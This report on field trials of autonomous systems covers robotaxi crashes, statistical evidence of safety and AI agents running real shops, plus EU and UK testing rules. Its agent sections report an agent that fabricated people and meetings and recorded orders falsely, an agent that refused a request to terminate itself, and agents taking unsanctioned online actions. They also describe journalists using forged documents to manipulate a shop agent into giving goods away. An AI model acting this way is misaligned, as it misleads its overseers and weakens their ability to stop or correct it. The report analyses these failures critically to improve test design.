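Koopman, who pieced the timeline together from Cruise's investigation reports, argues that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a collision between them. It then lost track of her. When she entered the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would still have prevented contact. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

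The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later, it started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because a wheel was slipping against her body and the software registered a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering consultancy Exponent found had led the car to move again after hitting the woman. The software incorrectly identified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. It registered a side impact and pulled over to get out of the traffic.

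Pulling over is usually sensible, and San Francisco had criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked streets and emergency vehicles. The industry calls the state a car tries to reach by pulling over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, which needn't have the lowest risk. In this case, the car's least dangerous option was to stay where it was.

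Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving, and could see and hear what had happened. If the car had waited for their permission to move, they could probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision. It would cause little disruption because collisions are rare, and making sure that nobody is under the car is worth blocking a lane.

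Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety operators too early, since a person in the car would have noticed that it had run someone over. The Tempe crash is weak evidence against relying on such a person, because Uber's operator had the very different task of catching one bad moment in hours of uneventful driving. An operator in San Francisco would only have had to react to a loud and obvious collision, and might have prevented the dragging even after missing everything that led up to it.

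A safe stop also requires someone to get help. A bystander called emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. When rescuers arrived, they had to use the car's communication system to ask remote staff to keep the car still.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) ended Cruise's commercial service in the state on the grounds that the cars were not safe and that the company had failed to disclose that one of them moved again after its first stop, dragging a pedestrian. The DMV says the video it saw in a meeting the day after the crash ended at the first stop. Cruise's lawyers conclude that staff played or tried to play the full video but had connection problems. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the DMV at that meeting, although more than 100 employees knew about it. Such omissions seriously weaken staged exposure, because regulators rely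 on developers for much of the evidence about whether a car is ready for the next step.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said the update would have kept the car where it was. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the federal road safety agency's investigation, notes that the company has since ceased operations.

### How many miles are enough?

Cruise said the collision was its first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. NHTSA later counted five collisions with pedestrians in the company's data, three of which caused injuries, perhaps because the agency covered a different period or defined injuries differently. Even if Cruise's figure was right, five million miles without a pedestrian injury are limited evidence of safety.

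Suppose injuries happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of an injury in a very short stretch of $h$ miles is about $\lambda h$. A record of $n$ miles contains $n/h$ such stretches, so the chance that all of them are free of injuries is

$$(1-\lambda h)^{n/h} \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

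$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

On the day before the collision, Cruise's record was therefore compatible with a rate as high as one pedestrian injury per 1.7 million miles, though the true rate may have been lower.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than this, a company would need

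$$n=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the company would need about 96 deaths ($(1.96/0.2)^2$), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Uber's cars had driven their Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each drive covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they drove 560,000 miles. Even if nobody had died, that distance would have ruled out only rates above one death per 187,000 miles, almost 500 times the human rate.

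The same formula applies to small robots. A delivery robot that has travelled 1,000 km without injuring anyone could still have an injury rate of up to one per 333 km. At 20 km a day, that would be an injury every 17 days. The robot may well be safe, but the company needs other evidence to show this, such as the robot's weight and speed or tests with dummies.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Alphabet's Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo claims that, compared with human drivers, its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

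Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if human drivers would have had 100 crashes with pedestrians over the same distance and Waymo's cars had eight (both numbers are invented), the 95% interval for the reduction would be 84% to 97%. Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. At the US rate, about one death would be expected over that distance, with a 34% chance of none, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate.

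The comparison also depends on which drivers a company chooses. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. It is the right standard if robotaxis replace typical drivers, but too low if they replace sober professionals in new cars. Koopman criticises Exponent's account of the Cruise collision for switching between standards, judging the car variously as a superior robot, an immature one and a reasonable human driver.

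How a robotaxi's conduct in a collision is judged can depend heavily on the standard used, as a case from January 2026 shows. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact and hit the child much less hard than an attentive human driver would have.

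That may be true of a human who approached at the same speed. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and a car going just under 16 mph that braked just as hard from the same spot would have stopped in time. A careful driver who saw a double-parked car near a school might have slowed below that speed before any child appeared.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, once while a pupil was still in the road. At least five happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The company then issued a recall, which for robotaxis usually means a software update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry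 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it.

### Floods and snow

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. On faster roads, the cars might detect standing water and slow down without stopping, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

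Fox Business, citing regulators, calls this the first incident, but WSOC-TV reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April. The earlier case may have fallen outside the recall, which concerned only faster roads, but it should still have been a warning.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the April 20 incident. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it is limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur and working on further software safeguards. Waymo was right to restrict the cars while it looked for a fix, but a map of flood-prone areas can't include every street that might flood because of a blocked drain.

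Waymo has tested cars in snow for several winters, including in Michigan. However, most of the cities where it offered rides in May 2026, such as Phoenix, Los Angeles, Miami and Houston, get little or no snow. Its headline crash comparisons therefore mostly cover driving on bare roads. Uber's restrictions in Tempe similarly excluded heavy rain and accumulated snow.

### Dark traffic lights, police officers and crowds

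A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late.

In an invented example, 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, the workers get about 13 requests a minute and can easily keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, they get 80 a minute, and the queue grows by 40 a minute. Waiting for remote help is a good rule after a single collision, but not when the whole fleet needs help at the same time. The $3/n$ bound also assumes that events are independent, which they were not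 during the power cut.

In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead seemed clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (roughly, "Driverless taxis have two more major safety faults"). Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

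In all three collisions, in Tempe, San Francisco and at this junction, the software failed to retain information about a person. Uber's discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a woman whom another car had just hit, and Waymo's did not retain the officer's signal once he was out of sight. Drivers have to remember people they can't currently see, and testers can easily check whether software does the same by hiding a dummy behind a van on a closed course.

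Waymo has also had repeated trouble with roadworks. In June 2026, it recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. Between 1 October and 6 November, another eight cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways in the rest of the US. It said that none of the incidents in closed lanes since October had caused a collision or injury. The incidents show that an update or a new restriction needs its own test, because miles driven before a change are not evidence that the change works.

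Crowds are a problem even for a car that detects everyone around it. In February 2024, people in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo car, broke its windows and set it on fire. A two-tonne car can't safely push through a crowd, so standing still was the right response, but it would have endangered any passengers. A developer could prepare by keeping cars away from street festivals and giving remote staff a quick way to contact the police.

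### Why easy miles don't count towards snow or crowds

A company can drive 100 million miles and still know little about snow. The following shares are invented, but they show what a record without a single injury would prove in each condition:

| Condition | Miles driven | Injury rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Dry or slightly wet roads | 95,000,000 | 1 per 32 million miles |
| Heavy rain | 4,890,000 | 1 per 1.6 million miles |
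| Snow | 100,000 | 1 per 33,000 miles |
| Dense crowds | 10,000 | 1 per 3,300 miles |

The average over all 100 million miles would hide a large difference in safety between conditions. If the cars had 50 times as many injuries per mile on snow as on dry roads, driving 0.1% of the miles on snow would raise the overall injury rate by only about 5%. In a city where 10% of winter miles are on snow, the same cars' winter injury rate would be almost six times their rate on dry roads.

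Much of a robotaxi's software is the same in all weather, so dry miles are some evidence of how it will perform in snow. They show that the computers don't crash and that the car obeys traffic lights. But many failures in snow have causes that don't exist on a dry road. Snow hides lane markings and can cover sensors, and pedestrians walk in the road when nobody has cleared the pavement. Cars also need more room to stop. Braking from 30 mph takes about 11 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, and about 46 metres with 0.2, typical of packed snow.

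In testing how a robotaxi handles crowds, the number of encounters with pedestrians matters more than the number of miles driven. On the stretch of road where Herzberg died, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours, and a nearby concert had probably raised that number. An average of 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on the same stretch. Most of Uber's 50,000 drives along the route must have passed without anyone stepping into the road, so they provided little evidence of what the car would do when someone did.

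Companies also tend to avoid difficult conditions, which protects the public but adds nothing to their record in those conditions. A company that wants to expand from Phoenix to a snowy city should therefore go back to the second step for at least one winter, with an attentive operator in the car, even if it has carried millions of passengers in sunny weather.

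## Software agents in a working shop and on the live internet

AI agents that exist only as software can also be tested in the field. One way is to have an agent run a small business for weeks, with real stock, real money and customers who bargain, joke and pressure it. Most tests of language models, the programs behind these agents, are short and start from a blank record each time. In a shop, the effects of earlier decisions carry over. If the agent orders too much on Monday, the extra stock is still there on Friday, and a customer who got a discount last week will probably ask for another.

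### A month in an office shop

In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report on this first phase, calls the agent Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

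Claudius could search the web, change prices, keep notes and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its "context window", the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. It also had a tool for emailing wholesalers and asking for physical help, but this could not send real emails. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and they also restocked the shelves.

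Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for sensitive items. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only noted the request. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

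Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and others then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become an office joke. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A shop that gives everyone 25% off needs a mark-up of at least a third to break even. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

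On 31 March, Claudius described discussing restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote in its notes about a meeting, which never took place, where security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal.

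Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The agent recovered through a second fabrication, so nobody could count on it recovering the next time. With one episode in one month, the 95% interval for the rate runs from one every three years to more than five a month.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent got a database of customers and orders, a web browser, a stock list showing what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Clothius, designed merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The shop also expanded to New York and London.

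Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the forced checks among the most useful changes because they led to higher prices and more realistic delivery times. That's plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. The team had machines in three cities and could have compared versions by giving each machine a different one.

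After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. The extra refunds and credits could cancel out the savings. With invented figures, 80 fewer discounts of $2.50 would save $200, but 20 more refunds of $10 would cost $200. Seymour's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message it put revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

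Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite the agent acting as its chief executive. That agent and the one running the shop sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so the chief executive was a poor check on the agent running the shop.

People still had to step in when the agents made bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic says the agents needed a great deal of human support, but it doesn't count the interventions. A weekly count would show whether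 the agents needed less help as they became more profitable.

### Journalists as customers

In November 2025 Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try both versions of the shop over three weeks. The columnist Joanna Stern, who wrote about the trial, stocked the machine. The first version followed its rules strictly when only a handful of her colleagues were in the chat, but became less strict once nearly 70 journalists had joined. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a day of free goods. After another cited a made-up company rule, it cut all prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

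The second version, with Seymour Cash in charge, arrived after a week. It rejected price cuts for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged company papers and minutes of a board meeting that suspended all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

Group size matters because it can take only one person to talk the agent into a disastrous decision. Suppose each person has a 3% chance of doing so each week (an invented figure). The weekly chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with five people ($1 - 0.97^5$) and 88% with 70. A trial with a few polite colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a large office.

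The journalists were also trying to break the shop, and few ordinary customers would spend hours trying to get a free bag of crisps. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models the company gives its users. The newsroom trial is best treated as a test of what a determined group can do to an agent. This is still useful to know, because a fraudster might well write 140 messages to get a PlayStation.

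A 2026 trial at *Fortune* had almost the opposite result. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters asked Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and presented a request as official. Vendo rejected it and also refused to buy firearms. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

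### Two businesses open to the street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the agent got $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Two employees do the physical work.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, five months after it opened. The budget was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Five months' rent is $37,500. If the rent came out of the budget, only $2,500 of the $40,000 spent went to stock, wages and tokens beyond what sales covered. Andon Labs was probably paying some of these costs separately,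 so the experiment has most likely lost more than the balance shows.

It's also unclear how much the agent decides. A post under the agent Luna's name in *On Running a Real Business* claims that no human approved the agent's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand, but the SFGate reporter writes that people have to rubber-stamp its decisions. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. An agent's own account is weak evidence, given that Claudius recorded a meeting that never happened. A log of who approved each decision would settle the question.

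Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona drew up a task list from the lease and hired two baristas, and that the café took in more than $4,000 in 14 days. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If both payments came in during those two weeks, they made up almost a third of revenue. AJC's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that by sometime in May, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, although much of the spending went to one-time setup costs.

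Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the tokens cost at least as much as customers spent. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in about a third of the average daily sales from the first two weeks. Curiosity probably inflated those early sales, as it does with robots on the street. But the losses alone don't show that the agents were at fault, because many cafés with human managers fail too, and neither trial included a similar shop run by a person.

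Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that he doubts humans can run a vending machine much better than the AI, but he gave no figures to support this. He also said that agents perform better in simpler businesses, which fits the results in San Francisco and Stockholm.

### Losing the thread and giving in

Some of these failures come from running an agent for a long time and others from social pressure. A long run acts as a stressor, while a forged document is closer to a disturbance, and each needs its own test.

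Andon Market is the clearest case of an agent's performance declining over a long run. Luna wrote a staff handbook when the shop opened but later lost it from its memory. When an employee kept arriving late, leaving the shop closed for hours, Luna took months to act. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna dismissed the employee after people at Andon Labs reminded it of the handbook. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a stray coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. Nobody was trying to deceive Luna in either case. Vendo's trouble with parallel orders suggests that a heavy load can have similar effects much sooner.

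An agent can give in to pressure from customers without having run for long. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be helpful makes it too willing to grant requests, which would affect it from the first day. Better memory wouldn't fix that, and might even help a customer who asks for the same discount as last week.

The two can also combine. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed in the newsroom because its context window had filled up, making it harder to keep track of its goals and rules. On this view, 140 messages work partly by weakening the influence of the original instructions. The team could test this by showing the forged minutes to a copy of the agent that has not yet spoken to anyone. If the copy also gives everything away, the failure did not require a long run. If it refuses, the team could add the earlier conversations gradually to see when it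 gives in.

### Did simulation predict the result?

Before the office trial, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had published Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Simulated customers buy according to a formula that includes the price, the weather and the day of the week, and they don't talk to the agent.

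In a 2025 paper's simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money running a real shop in an office. The simulation therefore gave too optimistic a forecast of profit, and one likely reason is that its customers couldn't ask for discounts. But results also varied greatly between simulated runs of the same model, so the month in the office may have been unlucky. Running several shops with the same version of the model would have made the comparison fairer.

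The simulation did better at predicting how an agent loses track of what it is doing. Every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in long digressions. The identity episode and Vendo's false records were similar failures, though Claudius recovered within about a day, whereas the simulated agents rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. This is only limited evidence against the explanation for the newsroom failure, because nobody in the simulation was arguing with the agent.

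A simulation is therefore a sensible first test for decline, because developers can repeat it many times without bothering anyone. But it can include only the social pressure they think of. They could add a customer who begs for discounts, but they would probably not have thought of the Soviet vending machine.

### Realism at other people's risk

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw agents take unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Developers halted some evaluations that summer after tests had reached real organisations. Realistic tests of agents, including field trials, need outside systems and people who respond as they normally would. These people then bear part of the risk, usually without knowing about the test.

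Unlike Anthropic's employees and the journalists, who knew they were dealing with an experiment, the café's suppliers and the Stockholm police had not agreed to one. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when it noticed a mistake it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes these examples from Andon Labs' own account, considers such experiments unethical because they take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants a human to check every outgoing action that affects others.

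In an April post about the San Francisco shop, quoted by Observer, Andon Labs' founders had argued that AI-run businesses are coming anyway and that they would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor them closely. This is a reasonable case for running a shop or a café, but not for sending unchecked sketches to the police. An employee could have stopped the application, and the team would still have learned that the agent draws streets it hasn't seen.

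A limited budget is the easiest safeguard. It caps what the developer can lose, but it does little to protect outsiders, because emailing a supplier costs the agent almost nothing. It also hides how the agent would handle larger sums. Andon Market's employees work for Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay. This rightly protects them from the agent's mistakes, but it means the trial can't fully test whether the agent could keep a business with a payroll running.

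Human approval protects outsiders better. In the second phase of Project Vend, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. This slows the business down, and the results then describe the agent and its reviewer together. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 orders, 50 of them bad, and a reviewer catches 45, so the agent's error rate is 5% but the shop's is 0.5%. The team can measure both rates if it records each order before review. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully after a few hundred sensible orders, much as the safety operator in Tempe stopped watching the road.

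Simulated services, like the email tool in the first phase, keep strangers out of the trial. But staff who play a wholesaler know about the experiment and are probably more patient than a real one, and they won't go bankrupt or deliver the wrong goods unless someone scripts it. The agent may also notice that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Anthropic concedes that its set-up was somewhat deceptive and that Claudius discovered parts of the deception, including that it was using Slack when its instructions had said email.

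Teams can combine these safeguards according to who would be harmed by a mistake. An agent can set the price of crisps by itself, because the developer loses money if the price is wrong, while a person reviews mail to suppliers and authorities before it is sent. Developers can also expand the agent's contacts in stages, as with robotaxis, starting with simulated services, then colleagues, then the public.

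The team also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. When a *Fortune* employee asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, it refused. That may be the right answer to a customer, but the operator has to be able to block the agent's card and close its accounts. Orders already placed stay open after that, so somebody has to go through them and call the suppliers.

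## Rules and safety standards for trials among the public

Few places have rules written for trials of robots or AI agents among the public. San Francisco capped the number of delivery robots on its pavements, but Nepal had no applicable rules when a team wanted to take a humanoid up Everest. The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing AI systems "in real-world conditions", including a requirement to obtain consent, which is hard to do in a crowd.

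### The AI Act's conditions for a test

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system is sold or put into service, but not real-world testing. A company can develop a robot in its own hall without following the Act, but may have to follow it once testing moves to a station. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A university robot that nobody plans to sell may therefore be exempt even when tested on the street.

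Real-world testing, as defined in the Act and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, is close to a field trial. The system is tested temporarily for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether it meets the Act's requirements. Such a test doesn't count as putting the system on the market, so the provider doesn't have to prove conformity first.

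Most of the Act's requirements concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 60 lets providers test these systems on real people under several conditions:

- The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The plan sets out the test's aims, methods, place, population and duration.
- The authority approves the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.
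- The provider registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no longer than six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and giving reasons.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and the provider protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- The provider can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
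- Participants give informed consent.

The provider must also report serious incidents, and must suspend the test if it can't quickly reduce the danger. The authority can make unannounced inspections.

Two of these safeguards are weaker than they look. A test can be approved just because an overworked authority hasn't reviewed the plan. The registration includes an identification number and the provider's contact details, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9*. But only the authorities and the European Commission can see it unless the provider agrees to publish it, so a passenger who meets a strange robot can't count on finding it in the database.

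The condition on reversing decisions suits software better than robots. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom a program rejected, but once a robot has stepped on someone's foot, nobody can undo it.

Article 61 requires people's consent before they take part in a test, and they must first learn its purpose, conditions and duration. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The provider must tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed, date and document their consent, and give them a copy. The European Commission's *Recital 141* justifies these guarantees by the possible consequences of testing for individuals. The police can test systems without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

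### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus changed which systems Article 60 covers but did not change Articles 2(8) or 61.

Article 60 originally applied only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some biometric systems. It now also applies to AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, which include toys, lifts and medical devices. Machinery was in Section A, but the Omnibus moved it to Section B, alongside cars and aircraft. Article 60 still doesn't cover Section B. For those products, the Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets each member state allow real-world tests if it first adopts a framework for them and notifies the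 Commission.

The dates now differ by type of rule:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 60 and 61 on testing | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements in machinery law | by 2 August 2028 |

The first date, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, did not change. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, so the testing rules apply before the rules that define their scope. A cautious provider would follow the testing rules anyway, since a test that starts now is probably for a product that will be on sale in 2028.

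### A robot in a railway station

Suppose a railway company in an EU country wants to run a three-month trial of a two-legged robot that guides passengers to their platforms. The robot is machinery, so Article 60 doesn't cover it. Article 60a might, but only if the robot counts as high-risk.

Whether a robot counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends largely on whether the law requires an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A robot that relies on a neural network to detect people and stop is arguably high-risk, although it isn't settled whether a network that no longer learns is "self-evolving". If a conventional laser scanner does the same job, the robot probably isn't high-risk, whatever its weight or speed, and the Act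 would then require neither a test plan nor consent.

If the robot also guessed passengers' emotions from their faces, that function would fall under Annex III, and Article 60 would apply to it directly.

If the robot is high-risk because of its neural network, the company needs its country to have a framework under Article 60a. Without one, the Act provides a route for the test only within a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development of new systems. Other EU and national law may still permit the test, so the company would have to ask the authorities before bringing the robot to the station.

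If there is a framework, the company and the authority have to agree on a test plan, and silence does not count as agreement. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, including the six-month limit, oversight and consent. It can omit registration and the ability to reverse decisions. Omitting reversal makes sense for a machine that moves, but the registration exemption seems to be a mistake, because Article 61 requires the company to give participants the registration number.

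It's harder to say who has to consent. The Act requires consent from "subjects", whom it defines as people who participate in the test. This is one way to apply the definition:

| Person in the station | Participant? |
|---|---|
| Volunteer whom the company recruits to follow the robot | Yes |
| Passenger who asks the robot for directions | Probably |
| Passenger who has to walk around the robot | Unclear |
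| Passenger on another platform | No |

On a narrow reading, only people who choose to take part are participants. A wide reading also includes the passenger who walks around the robot, because a trial of how a robot moves through crowds uses that passenger's reactions as data. The wide reading is reasonable, but it would make the trial almost impossible. If 60,000 people a day pass through the station and explaining the test to each takes one minute, the company would need 125 employees working eight-hour shifts just to ask for consent. Even if 95% of passengers agreed, the chance that all of the 30 people nearest the robot had agreed would be 21% ($0.95^{30}$).

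Authorities will therefore probably choose the narrow reading. The Act's strongest protection would then cover volunteers, who have already accepted the robot, but not commuters, who have no say.

### What a trial safety case has to argue

For automated vehicles, the UK relies on an operator who can step in and a written argument that the trial is safe, and doesn't ask other road users for consent. An earlier version of the UK government's *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling* states that the law requires a safety driver or operator who is ready and able to override the vehicle. This person can be outside the vehicle but must watch both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, even without an alert from the vehicle. The update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) lists a revision on 24 June 2026 that simplified and clarified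 these requirements.

The written argument is called a safety case. It starts from a claim, such as "this trial is acceptably safe on this route", breaks it down into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For a shuttle bus near a school, the team would have to argue that it has:

1. identified the hazards on the route, including children who run into the road;
2. kept the trial within conditions the bus can handle;
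3. trained the operator, and shown that the override works every time;
4. planned what to do after a collision or a software change.

The British standards body BSI published a specification for such arguments, PAS 1881, *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing*, in 2020. It leaves the safety of the vehicle itself to separate assessments but relies on their results. A safety case can therefore follow the specification and still be wrong if, for example, the assessment of the brakes was wrong. BSI also says that compliance doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept the safety case.

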